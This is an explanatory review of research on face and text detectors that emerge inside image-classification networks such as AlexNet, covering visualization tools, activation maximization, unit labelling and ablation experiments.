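# Face and text detectors in image networks trained without face or text labels

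## How face and text detectors were found in an ImageNet network

Image-recognition networks are programs that learn to name what is in a photograph by adjusting millions of numbers, called weights, until their answers mostly match the labels people gave to a large set of example pictures. Researchers sometimes find a component inside such a network that responds to one recognizable kind of thing, and occasionally no label mentions that thing. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues reported a case of this in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015). Some components of their network responded to faces and others to text, although neither "face" nor "text" was among the 1,000 classes it had learned to sort photographs into. Bolei Zhou and colleagues had described a similar effect in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), where networks that learned only to name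 scenes contained detectors for objects.

A *unit* is any single component of a network whose response researchers study, and its *activation* is the number it outputs for a given image. Researchers call a unit a *detector* when it seems to respond to one kind of thing, but how strictly they test this varies a lot. Yosinski and colleagues set no numerical test and called a unit a face detector if they saw it respond to faces.

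### The network and its labels

ImageNet here means the training set of the 2012 ImageNet challenge, about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The organizers collected the photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and each one has a single correct label (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). A photograph of an angler holding up a tench has the label "tench", which doesn't record the angler's face or the lettering on the angler's cap. Faces are still common in the set. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) found at least one face in 17% of the photographs.

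The network was a close copy of AlexNet, the design introduced in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012). AlexNet has 60 million weights in five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected layers (fc6 to fc8). The last layer, fc8, outputs one number for each of the 1,000 classes, and a final step turns these numbers into probabilities.

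A convolutional layer applies the same small filters, each a block of weights, across the whole image. At each position, the network multiplies the values from the layer below by a filter's weights, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The results for one filter form a map of activations laid out like the image, and researchers call a filter with its map a *channel*. AlexNet's conv5 layer has 256 channels, each with a 13 by 13 map, for a total of 43,264 activations. If a channel responds to faces and there is a face in the upper left of the image, the high activations appear in the upper left of the map.

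The network learns its filters during training; nobody designs them. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe the usual training procedure, which they applied to a variant of AlexNet. The network takes in a photograph and outputs its 1,000 class probabilities. A loss function turns the probability p of the correct class into a penalty, −log p, which is near zero when p is near 1 and grows as p falls. Backpropagation then calculates, from the output layer back, how a small change in each weight would affect the penalty, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly to lower it. Zeiler and Fergus did this with batches of 128 photographs, for 70 passes through the training set, which took about 12 days on one graphics card.

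The label affects training only through that penalty. A conv5 filter has no target of its own and changes only because of how its output affects the class probabilities several steps later. So if a filter ends up responding to faces, either that response helped the network recognize tench, bridegrooms or some other classes, or it was a by-product of changes that helped.

### The toolbox

Yosinski and colleagues released their software as the Deep Visualization Toolbox. It displays the activations of a trained network while the network processes a picture or the live feed from a webcam. For conv5 the screen shows all 256 maps at once, as small grey squares in a 16 by 16 grid. The user picks a channel, and the toolbox enlarges its map and fills several other panes:

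- the nine training images that most excite the channel, cropped to the relevant patch
- deconvolution pictures, which highlight the parts of an image that caused the response, both for the live image and for those nine
- nine synthetic images, which an optimization procedure built from scratch to excite the channel

Deconvolution, Zeiler and Fergus's method, in effect runs the network backwards from one activation. The program sets every other activation in the layer to zero and then undoes the layers one at a time. To undo pooling, in which the network kept only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, the program returns that value to its original position, which it recorded during the forward pass. It also sets negative values to zero and applies the same filters in flipped form. The result is a faint picture of whatever drove the response. The method is useful because a photograph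 that excites a channel usually contains several things. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's examples, the nine patches that most excite a channel seem to have little in common, but the deconvolution pictures show the grass in the background.

The toolbox computes only some of this live. According to Ecosyste.ms' *DeepVis Toolbox*, a copy of the software's documentation, finding the top nine images for every unit among the 1.3 million photographs took 40 hours. The toolbox therefore loads those images, and the synthetic ones, from ready-made files. With the webcam, a user can walk closer, turn sideways, or cover part of an object and watch the map change.

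### Channel 151

The face detector that Yosinski and colleagues describe most fully is channel 151 of conv5. The nine training images that activate it most strongly all show human faces. It also responded to a cat's face in front of the webcam and to lions' faces in a photograph. The researchers report that it continued to respond despite changes in scale, pose, lighting and surroundings.

The cat showed that channel 151 responds to more than human faces, which its top nine images alone would not have revealed. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of these techniques, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) warn that the top nine images may reflect only one of several kinds of thing that a unit responds strongly to. The 2015 paper describes another such channel, whose top nine images show dogs but which also responds to flowers.

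There is much less evidence for text detectors than for face detectors. Yosinski and colleagues list detectors for text, flowers, fruit and faces on conv4 and conv5, and write that anyone can find such units by moving objects in front of the camera. But they don't identify any text channel by number or describe testing one across sizes, typefaces or scripts.

The researchers were surprised by how local the representation was. They had expected some layers to store "face" as a pattern spread over many channels, none of which means much by itself. They also noticed that much of the computation in the lower layers, including the face response on conv5, was more robust than that in the layers above. When a person was in view but no object from the 1,000 classes was, camera noise alone made the output probabilities jump around, and fc6 and fc7 were similarly sensitive.

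Yosinski and colleagues explain the detectors in one sentence, saying that the network learns to identify faces and text because these "represent useful partial information" for a later decision about the class. This fits with how training works. For example, a face might make a necktie below it more likely, and lettering might suggest a packet or a van. But they did not test this explanation, so some detectors could still be by-products. A test might compare networks trained with and without faces in the pictures, or switch off channel 151 and see which classes the network recognizes less well.

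### Building an image that excites a unit

The synthetic images come from *activation maximization*, which the survey by Nguyen and colleagues traces to Erhan, Bengio and others in 2009. It is roughly training turned around: the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Let x be the image, 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, and a(x) the activation of the chosen unit. The gradient ∂a/∂x has one entry for each of the 154,587 colour values in x, and each entry gives the rate at which a would rise if that value went up a little. The procedure starts from a random image and repeats the update

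x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

which breaks down as follows:

1. Run x forward through the network to get a(x).
2. Run backpropagation from the unit down to the pixels to get ∂a/∂x.
3. Add the gradient to the image, multiplied by a small step size η.
4. Apply r, an operation that makes the image slightly more regular, for instslightly smoother.
5. Go back to the start, and stop when the activation is high enough or after a fixed number of steps.

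Without r, the result is usually noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image made this way for the "bell pepper" output of an AlexNet-type network. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person can't recognise anything in it. The objective contains only a(x), so it doesn't favour images that resemble photographs, and the vast majority of possible pixel arrays don't resemble them. Yosinski and colleagues also point to earlier work on the locally linear behaviour of these networks. This behaviour helps to explain why so many unnatural images produce extreme activations, since tiny changes to many pixels add up when they all push the activation in the same direction.

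Yosinski and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for why the noise is so fine-grained. The filters in conv1 respond to edges, some coarse and some fine. Photographs contain more energy at coarse scales, and in one experiment the five coarsest edge filters had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five finest. A conv2 unit that uses both needs larger weights on the fine filters to make up for their weak signals. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so the larger weights amplify it at the fine filters, and the pixels receive too much fine detail.

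Their remedy was to combine four versions of r:

- *Decay* multiplies every pixel value by 1 − θ, where θ is a small number, so that a few extreme pixels cannot dominate.
- *Gaussian blur* removes fine detail. It is slow to compute, so the program can apply it every few steps.
- *Clipping by norm* sets a pixel to zero if its colour values are small compared with those of the other pixels. Otherwise every pixel in the picture drifts towards some pattern that helps the unit a little, and the main object gets lost.
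- *Clipping by contribution* sets a pixel to zero if the unit's activation hardly depends on it. Measuring this exactly would take a separate forward pass for each of the 51,529 pixels. The program instead multiplies each pixel's colour values by their gradients, adds the three products and takes the absolute value, which approximates the same quantity from a single gradient.

Decay, blur and clipping each helped somewhat when used alone, but too much decay made the optimization fail, and too much clipping made the images harder to read. Yosinski and colleagues therefore tried 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the results and kept four. The combination they thought best overall has a decay of 0.0001, which keeps 99.99% of every pixel value at each step, a blur of width 1.0 every 4 steps, and no clipping. Another of the four has no decay, half the blur width, and clips the 90%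 of pixels that contribute least.

The researchers chose settings that produced recognizable images, and r restricts the search to such images. A synthetic face for channel 151 is therefore good evidence that face-like patterns excite the channel, but not that they excite it most, since an unregularized search might find noise that excites it more. Nguyen and colleagues add that runs from different random starts often end in similar images, so the method can miss another kind of image that a unit responds to.

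### Earlier sightings

Researchers had already found face units in a network trained without any labels. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a nine-layer network on single frames from 10 million YouTube videos to reconstruct each frame from a sparse internal code. They then tested every unit on 37,000 pictures, including 13,026 faces, trying 20 activation thresholds per unit and keeping the best. The best unit distinguished faces from other objects with 81.7% accuracy. Answering "no face" every time would score 64.8%. The best unit in the same network before training scored 67.0%, so choosing the best of many units explains little of the result.

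They also tested where such units come from by using a standard face-finding program to remove the training frames that contained faces, then training again. The best unit then reached only 72.5% accuracy, slightly below the 74% reached by the best of 100,000 image patches used as plain templates. The faces came from a dedicated face collection and the other objects from ImageNet, so a unit could have gained some accuracy from differences in framing or photographic style. Even so, the study includes a measured error rate and a manipulated training set, and the 2015 paper has neither. The study covers human faces, cat faces and bodies, but not text.

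The earlier evidence for text detectors comes from networks trained with labels. Zeiler and Fergus, whose network also learned from ImageNet, show a conv3 channel that responds most strongly to patches containing text. They also slid a grey square across a few test photographs and measured how it changed the response of the strongest fifth-layer channel and the probability of the correct class. In a picture of a car, the strongest channel responded to the lettering on the car, but the classifier depended most on the wheel. In another picture, the strongest channel responded to people's faces, but the classifier depended on the dog. Two photographs are limited evidence, but they show that a strong response to text or faces need not decide the class. This complicates a simple reading of the "useful partial information" idea, though the response may still be useful in other pictures.

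Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, searched more systematically for what activates a unit. They cut about 10 million candidate regions out of pictures that the network had not trained on, ranked the regions by how strongly they activated one unit just above conv5, and displayed the top 16. The units they show include some that respond to people, human faces and text. After ImageNet training, this network had trained further on a smaller set with 20 classes, which include "person" but not text, so the text unit is clearer evidence of a detector learned without labels for what it detects. The further training probably changed this layer only modestly, since it raised detection scores from 44.2 to 47.3 with features from this layer, compared with 44.7 to 54.2 with features from fc7. The face unit therefore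 probably also dates from the ImageNet stage, though the scores don't prove it.

### Limits of the 2015 evidence

Yosinski and colleagues' workshop paper mainly describes two tools, and its evidence on detectors consists of things they noticed while using those tools on one network. They say they hand-picked the synthetic images in their main display of hidden units for diversity and ease of interpretation, but they also published an image for every channel of all five convolutional layers, so readers could look at the rest. They note that not all channels correspond to natural parts of objects, but don't say how many do.

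The paper also reports no error counts, so readers can't tell what share of faces channel 151 misses or how often it responds to a clock dial or a round loaf. For the text units, it doesn't describe even the informal checks.

The researchers did not intervene on any unit. A person at the webcam can see the map for channel 151 brighten when a face comes into view. The display cannot show whether fc6 uses that signal, or for which of the 1,000 classes, because finding out requires changing the channel's output and measuring how the classification changes.

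## Which detectors form, and what in the training images decides it

Yosinski and colleagues supposed that their network had face and text detectors because faces and lettering help it choose a class. If so, a network trained for a different task should form different detectors. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* had already compared two copies of AlexNet, each trained from random weights on a different task. One learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes from 1.3 million photographs, most of them centred on an object. The other learned to name 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, from 2.4 million photographs in the Places collection. The scene network's labels named only the kind of scene, not the objects in it.

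### What the units in the two networks detect

Zhou and colleagues concentrated on pool5, which is conv5 after pooling has shrunk each of its 256 maps to 6 by 6. To find out which part of a picture a unit responds to, they used this procedure:

1. Run 200,000 pictures through the network, about half of objects and half of scenes, and keep the ones that activate the unit most.
2. Make about 5,000 copies of each, and in every copy cover a different spot with a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels.
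3. Run the copies through the network and record how much the unit's activation changes. A large change means that the covered spot mattered.
4. Line up the resulting maps on the position that responded most, and average them.

Each pool5 unit is connected to a square of the image 195 pixels wide, but the region it responded to measured 72 pixels wide on average in the scene network and 70 in the ImageNet network. A typical unit therefore depends on one fairly small part of the picture.

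Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then looked at the 60 pictures that activated each unit most, with the relevant region marked out. They typed a name for the common theme, crossed out pictures that did not fit, and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple colours and lines up to whole scenes. The researchers added three wrong pictures to each task, which workers had to reject before submitting. A unit's precision was the share of its 60 pictures that fitted the theme, so it measures only the unit's strongest responses. Around 60% of the units in each layer met the 75% precision threshold that Zhou and colleagues set.

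In the scene network, 15 pool5 units detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps. Units for the same object differed in what they detected best. Each lamp unit responded most strongly to a particular type of lamp, and the people units differed in how large the people were or what they were doing. The ImageNet network had 15 units for dogs and several more for parts of dogs, which makes sense given that many of its classes are dog breeds. The scene network also had 115 units that detected no object. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these units might respond to textures or parts, or that the network had not finished learning.

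### Useful objects and common objects

A network with 15 units for buildings and 6 for lamps might have formed more units for objects it saw more often, or for objects that were more useful for telling scenes apart. Zhou and colleagues compared the two explanations using the SUN database, 8,220 pictures of the same 205 kinds of scene in which people had marked and named the objects. They measured how common an object is by counting its appearances. They measured how useful it is by working out how well each object alone identifies each kind of scene, then counting the kinds of scene for which that object did best.

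The number of units per object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was and at 0.84 with how useful it was. Squaring these correlations shows that commonness alone accounts for about 29% of the variation in unit counts, and usefulness alone for about 71%.

Another of their experiments helps to explain the difference. They removed objects from a picture one at a time, always choosing the one that mattered least to the network's answer, and stopped just before the answer became wrong. In bedroom pictures, the bed remained 87% of the time, but the wall only 28%. Walls are everywhere indoors, so they do little to distinguish a bedroom from a kitchen.

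The comparison favours usefulness over frequency, but it can't fully separate the two, because an object that rarely appears can't be the best clue to many scenes. The study didn't vary how common an object was while keeping its usefulness fixed, and its correlations come from one network. They cover objects in general, with no separate analysis of faces or text.

### Are faces useful for ImageNet's classes?

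In ImageNet, 17% of the photographs contain a face. If the same rule holds there, a face detector will form only if faces are also more frequent in some classes than in others, and they are. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang and colleagues located faces with Amazon's detection software and had crowdworkers correct the results. In 106 of the 1,000 classes, more than half the photographs contain a face. The share runs from 97.5% for "bridegroom" down to 0.1% for "rock beauty", a saltwater fish. It is 59% across the clothing classes, 48% across musical instruments and 1.7% across birds. A photograph labelled as clothing is therefore about 35 times as likely to include a face as one labelled as a bird, so detecting a face helps a network rule out birds.

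Three of the ImageNet classes are kinds of people: "scuba diver", "bridegroom" and "baseball player". These labels directly reward recognizing people, even though ImageNet has no "face" label.

Yang and colleagues also tested how much the networks' accuracy depends on the faces. They trained 15 network designs on photographs with the faces blurred, tested them on blurred photographs, and compared them with networks trained on the originals. Blurring lowered top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five best guesses, by between 0.1 and 0.7 percentage points. The drop for AlexNet was 0.3 points. Covering the faces with plain grey lowered top-5 accuracy by 0.7 points on average.

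Although a face is an informative clue, these losses are small, partly because the average includes hundreds of classes where faces rarely appear. In classes where the blur covered at least 8% of the picture, the loss was about 4 points. Another reason is that a blurred face still shows that a person is there, as do the body and clothes around it, and networks trained on blurred pictures could learn to use these clues instead. The result is good evidence that a network can do without clear faces, but much weaker evidence that an ordinary network doesn't use them.

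Accuracy fell by 8.9 points for "harmonica", 8.7 for "mask" and 6.0 for "snorkel", the hardest-hit classes. These drops are less informative than they seem, because faces overlap these objects so much that the blur also damages the objects.

Yang and colleagues did not look for face units in the networks trained on blurred faces. In their closest experiment, they trained networks further on 5,000 portraits to recognize attributes such as smiling. AlexNet scored 55.5 out of 100 when it started from ordinary ImageNet training and 50.7 when it started from blurred training. Some larger networks showed no such loss, such as VGG13, which scored 59.0 with blurred training and 58.4 without. AlexNet may have learned something useful from clear faces, but this doesn't hold across designs.

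### Print in the labels and in the pictures

The claim that a network was trained without such labels needs more qualification for text than for faces. ImageNet's official class list, the *browse synsets*, includes "book jacket", "web site" and "scoreboard". None of these labels means "text", but it would be hard to recognize a book jacket without detecting the print on it. A text detector in a network trained on these classes is therefore less surprising than a lamp detector in a network trained only to recognize scenes.

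In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) measured how 20 ImageNet networks, including AlexNet, respond to text. They took 998 ImageNet photographs and pasted a random string of seven Latin letters, Hindi letters, Chinese characters or digits onto a copy of each. They then measured how well each class output's activation separated the marked copies from the originals. With Latin letters, Hindi letters and digits, the most responsive outputs were for classes associated with text, such as "web site" and "book jacket".

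Chinese characters gave much higher scores, in classes with no natural connection to writing, including "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". Bykov and colleagues attribute this to the training photographs, many of which carry watermarks. Earlier researchers had found that Chinese watermarks are associated with the "carton" label, so the watermark is a clue to the class for these networks. In GoogLeNet, one of the 20 networks, as many as 285 of the 1,000 outputs were sensitive to the Chinese strings.

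This fits the usefulness explanation well, since the same kind of mark matters more when it correlates with a label. It also extends to hidden units, as several networks had units in the layer just before the output that separated marked from unmarked pictures almost perfectly. The evidence is indirect, because Bykov and colleagues did not train a network on photographs without watermarks. Chinese characters also pack more strokes into the same space, which might account for part of the difference between scripts.

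### Training without any faces

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively Deprived*, trained AlexNet on ImageNet after removing pictures with faces. A face-detection program first screened the photographs. Two people then checked the rest, and the researchers removed any picture in which either person saw a human face, the face of another primate, or a face in a cartoon or artwork. They also dropped every class with fewer than 640 pictures left. The final set had 736 classes and 662,619 training photographs, about half the original number.

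Xu and colleagues then looked for face channels in conv5. They showed the network pictures from 205 categories, including faces, and averaged each channel's activation over its whole map. A channel counted as face-selective if its average was highest for faces and the gap between faces and the second-highest category was statistically significant.

An ordinary AlexNet had four face channels. The deprived network, which had never seen a face, had two, and they were much less selective. The average ratio of a channel's response to faces to its response to the next-highest category was 3.63 in the ordinary network and 1.29 in the deprived one. The researchers trained five more deprived copies, and each developed one or two face channels, so the result wasn't peculiar to one training run.

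In the ordinary network, the two best face channels responded more to upright faces than to the same faces upside down. The weaker channels in the deprived network showed no significant preference, but the test used only 20 faces and could have missed a small difference.

The deprived network's conv5 activations still contained enough information for a new classifier to learn faces. Trained on those activations, the classifier recognized 86.5% of face pictures as faces, compared with 93.9% for the ordinary network. The deprived network did slightly better at telling 133 people apart, with 69.3% correct against 65.9%.

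Xu and colleagues suggest that features learned from other objects can combine to produce a response to faces. This seems plausible, but animal faces are another possible source. The screening covered primates but left in dogs and cats, and ImageNet has many classes of both. Channel 151 in the 2015 network responded to cats and lions as well as people. The smaller training set could also explain some of the lost selectivity. The result also does not hold for every kind of network. When Le and colleagues removed faces from their video frames, their best unit did slightly worse than a plain template.

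### Networks with no training at all

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), Baek, Song and colleagues gave AlexNet's convolutional layers random weights. Without training the network, they showed it 200 greyscale pictures each of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. On average, 250 units in conv5 responded significantly more to faces than to any other class.

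Xu and colleagues tested whole channels, while Baek and colleagues tested each position in a channel's map separately and called each position a unit. By that count, conv5 has 43,264 units, and the 250 are about 0.6% of them. Baek and colleagues found that the same filter could prefer faces at one position and not at another. Such a channel might well fail Xu and colleagues' test, because averaging over the map would hide the preference.

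Their threshold was P < 0.001 for each unit. If no unit had a real preference, about 43 of the 43,264 would pass a single comparison by luck, and fewer would pass against every class, so luck alone doesn't explain why 250 passed. But a random filter can easily have a slight real preference, for instance because faces tend to have dark areas where chairs don't. Baek and colleagues' random networks also had units that preferred one of 39 ImageNet classes, such as gazania flowers, and classes with a simple and distinctive appearance tended to have more such units.

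The researchers did check the face units on four sets of new faces, and the units still responded more to these than to non-face pictures. Ordinary ImageNet training made the face units less selective on average than they were with random weights, and selectivity rose only when the researchers added extra face pictures to the training set. These effects of training are hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' results.

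Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, disagree that untrained networks have units that deserve to be called face units. They used a localizer, a fixed set of pictures that neuroscientists use to find brain regions that respond most strongly to faces, bodies or scenes. The localizer comes from the same public collection that Baek and colleagues adapted, so the choice of pictures is probably not the main reason for the disagreement, and the threshold is a more likely one.

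Dipani and Ratan Murty required a t-value above 7 in separate comparisons with each of the other categories. For two groups of n pictures, t is roughly d√(n/2), where d is the difference between the average responses divided by the typical spread of the responses. With 288 faces and 288 pictures of another category, t exceeds 7 only if d exceeds about 0.58. Baek and colleagues' threshold corresponds to a d of about 0.33, so a unit could pass with a preference a little over half as strong. Dipani and Ratan Murty also required the units to keep their preference on a separate set of pictures.

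All of the roughly 35 trained networks passed. None of the 20 untrained ones, including five random versions of AlexNet, met the standard across faces, bodies and scenes. Several had no units above the threshold, so others may have had a few. When the researchers lowered the threshold to t > 3, or a d of about 0.25, they found units in untrained networks, but the units' preferences did not consistently carry over to the new pictures.

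Both groups find weak preferences in random networks, but they disagree about whether to call them face selectivity. The stricter test seems more relevant to explaining a detector like channel 151, since Yosinski and colleagues were impressed that the channel kept responding across poses, sizes and lighting. Training could still build on a slight preference in a random network, but neither study followed individual units through training to check.

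### Faces in the pictures but no labels

The networks in the Xu study were trained with labels but without faces. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, studied the opposite case, eight networks of the ResNet50 design that learned from ImageNet's photographs without any labels. In this kind of training, a program makes altered copies of each photograph by cropping it, flipping it or changing its colours. It then adjusts the network's weights so that copies of the same photograph get similar codes, while various other rules prevent every photograph from getting the same code.

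Janini and Cichy picked out units that responded more to faces than to both objects and scenes, then checked them on two other sets of pictures, which included bodies and written symbols. In the last stage of all eight networks, the chosen units, 3.6% of the total, still had a higher average response to faces than to anything else. Units from earlier stages and from an untrained ResNet50 failed this check.

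The face units also responded more to animal faces and to objects that look like faces than to ordinary objects. But only one of the eight networks responded more to cartoon faces than to objects, and four responded more to objects.

These results mean that helping to choose a labelled class can't be the only reason face units form. They could still form because they help with the network's training task. A network trained this way has to recognize two crops as parts of the same photograph, and a face that appears in both is a good clue, since most other photographs don't contain one. Janini and Cichy did not test this by removing faces from the training pictures. They also used written symbols only for comparison, so their study doesn't show whether text units form without labels too.

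## What a network loses when such units are removed

Channel 151's response affects the classification only if later layers use it. A face channel can respond strongly to every face and still have no effect if fc6's weights on it are close to zero or if other units cancel its contribution.

Ablation tests whether the network relies on a unit. A researcher sets the unit's output to zero for every picture, changes nothing else, and measures accuracy again. Many researchers call this lesioning, after studies of people who lost an ability when one part of the brain was damaged. In 2018 two groups used this method and reached seemingly opposite conclusions about selective units.

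### Overall accuracy and the accuracy of single classes

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the most selective units are also the most important. They studied a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. For each unit, which in the convolutional networks meant a whole channel, they calculated

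selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. They then removed units one at a time and measured how much worse the network did on test pictures.

In the digit network, a unit's selectivity had a correlation of only 0.095 with the damage done by removing it. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage, though this came mostly from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective channels did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units, for instance by activation maximization, may be misleading.

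They also pointed out that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as faces. A channel that output 1 for every ImageNet photograph with a face and 0 for every other would be a perfect face detector, but on the index it would score as a fairly good bridegroom detector. Faces appear in 97.5% of the "bridegroom" photographs and about 17% of the rest, so its score would be (0.975 − 0.17) / (0.975 + 0.17), or 0.70.

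Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a unit does harm the network, but the harm falls on a few classes, so average accuracy changes little. They removed single units from AlexNet and from an 18-layer network, trained on either ImageNet or 365 kinds of scene from Places, and measured accuracy on each class. Removing a conv5 unit that responded to beds lowered the scene-trained AlexNet's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and 15 for "bedroom". With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points in one lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

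Other units showed the same pattern. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points, and for more than half of the conv5 units, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point, which agrees with the findings of Morcos and colleagues. A unit's class selectivity predicted the overall loss poorly but predicted the loss in the worst-hit class reasonably well.

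The worst of 365 classes will always look bad, partly by luck. Zhou and colleagues' comparison with random directions helps account for this, because luck would affect both measurements. They mixed the units of a layer into an equal number of random combinations and removed those one at a time. The worst-hit classes lost less than when the researchers removed actual units.

The study has one result related to text. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responded to trade signs on a white background most hurt the classes "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". These objects often carry lettering, so the result fits Yosinski and colleagues' idea of useful partial information. However, the unit may respond to the white background as much as to the letters, and the ablation can't separate the two.

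### Labelling units by overlap

Calling something a "bed unit" requires a way of deciding what it responds to. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced human impressions with a score. They assembled Broden, a collection of pictures in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials and other concepts, in most cases by marking the exact pixels. For each unit, the procedure is:

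1. Run all the pictures through the network and find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed.
2. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the picture and mark the area above the threshold.
3. Compare this area with the area that people marked for a concept, across the whole collection.
4. Divide the number of pixels in both areas by the number in at least one of them. This is the intersection over union, or IoU.
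5. Repeat for every concept and label the unit with the best match, provided that its IoU exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a unit's active area covers 50,000 pixels in total, people marked 30,000 pixels as "head", and 20,000 pixels are in both. The union is 50,000 + 30,000 − 20,000 = 60,000 pixels, and the IoU is 0.33. If only 3,200 pixels were in both, the IoU would be 3,200 / 76,800, or 0.042. The unit would still count as a head detector, even though 94% of its active area lay outside the pixels marked "head".

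The threshold is therefore lenient, but useful detectors can still have low scores because an enlarged 13 by 13 map can't follow an object's outline closely. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba used this test to count 49 object detectors of 21 kinds in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, with more of them for dogs than for anything else. The method can only find concepts that someone has marked in the pictures, so it would miss a unit for lettering if the collection had no masks for lettering.

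### Removing several units at once

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) combined this labelling with ablation. They used VGG-16, a deeper network than AlexNet, trained to name 365 kinds of scene. They labelled its units by comparing each unit's top 1% of activations with concepts marked by a computer vision model. One of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09, but a cut-off on its activation distinguished ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy, which weights airplanes and non-airplanes equally.

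For each type of scene, the researchers ranked the units by how much removing each one alone reduced the network's accuracy on that scene in the training pictures. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on other pictures. The four most important units for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed, of 512 | "Ski resort" against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
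|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing four units erased more than half of the network's advantage over guessing for ski resorts. Removing 20 erased nearly all of it, while accuracy over all scenes fell by less than one percentage point. Those 20 units alone were almost enough to recognize ski resorts. Across all 365 scenes, removing a scene's 20 most important units reduced accuracy for that scene to an average of 53.0%.

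This is strong evidence that a network can depend on detectors for things its labels don't name, but it concerns objects and landscape in a scene network, not faces or text.

### Removing face units

The most direct test of both is by Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. They trained a slightly modified AlexNet on ImageNet photographs without using its labels, by a method called Barlow Twins. This method pushes altered copies of the same photograph towards similar codes, as in the networks that Janini and Cichy studied. It also pushes the numbers in a code to be uncorrelated, so that they don't repeat the same information.

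The researchers identified selective units with a localizer containing 288 greyscale pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, plus 144 scrambled pictures. In the convolutional layers, a unit was one position in a channel's map. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other categories separately, after correction for the large number of tests. They found word-selective units in the same way. The preferences persisted on a second set of 80 colour pictures per category. Word-selective units can therefore form without labels, which Janini and Cichy's study had left open.

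The network had not been trained to classify images, so Prince and colleagues trained a classifier on the output of fc7 to sort pictures into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, keeping the rest of the network fixed. The classifier's top-5 accuracy was 61.5%. They then set all the face-selective units in all seven layers to zero at once and tested the classifier again without retraining.

The worst-hit classes included several dog breeds, "seat belt" and "cradle". ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so a few classes could show a large drop by chance. The researchers therefore used half of the pictures to choose the ten worst-hit classes and the other half to measure the drop. Top-5 accuracy in those ten classes fell by 53.2 points on average. When they removed the scene-selective units instead, accuracy in the same classes rose by 2.4 points.

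Removing the same number of randomly chosen units produced no meaningful differences between classes, so the damage depends on which units are removed, not just on how many. Classes that had activated the face units more strongly in the intact network tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of −0.61 between activation and change in accuracy. Removing only the most selective 1% of the face units in each layer gave a correlation of −0.54. In another test, silencing face units in the five convolutional layers reduced fc6's response to faces much more than its response to other pictures, so fc6's face responses depend partly on those in earlier layers.

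The losses on "seat belt" and "cradle" fit Yosinski and colleagues' explanation, since images in both classes often include people. The losses on dog breeds show that these units help to recognize dogs, and suggest that many of them respond to features that human and animal faces share, as channel 151 did with cats and lions. This loss is larger than the small loss from training on blurred faces, but those networks could learn to use other clues, while the lesioned network had no chance to adapt.

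The experiment removed large groups of units, so it doesn't show what a single face channel contributes. In fc6, 35.7% of all units preferred faces, bodies, scenes or words. Prince and colleagues also found selective units in an AlexNet trained with the 1,000 labels, but the lesion results come from the network trained without them.

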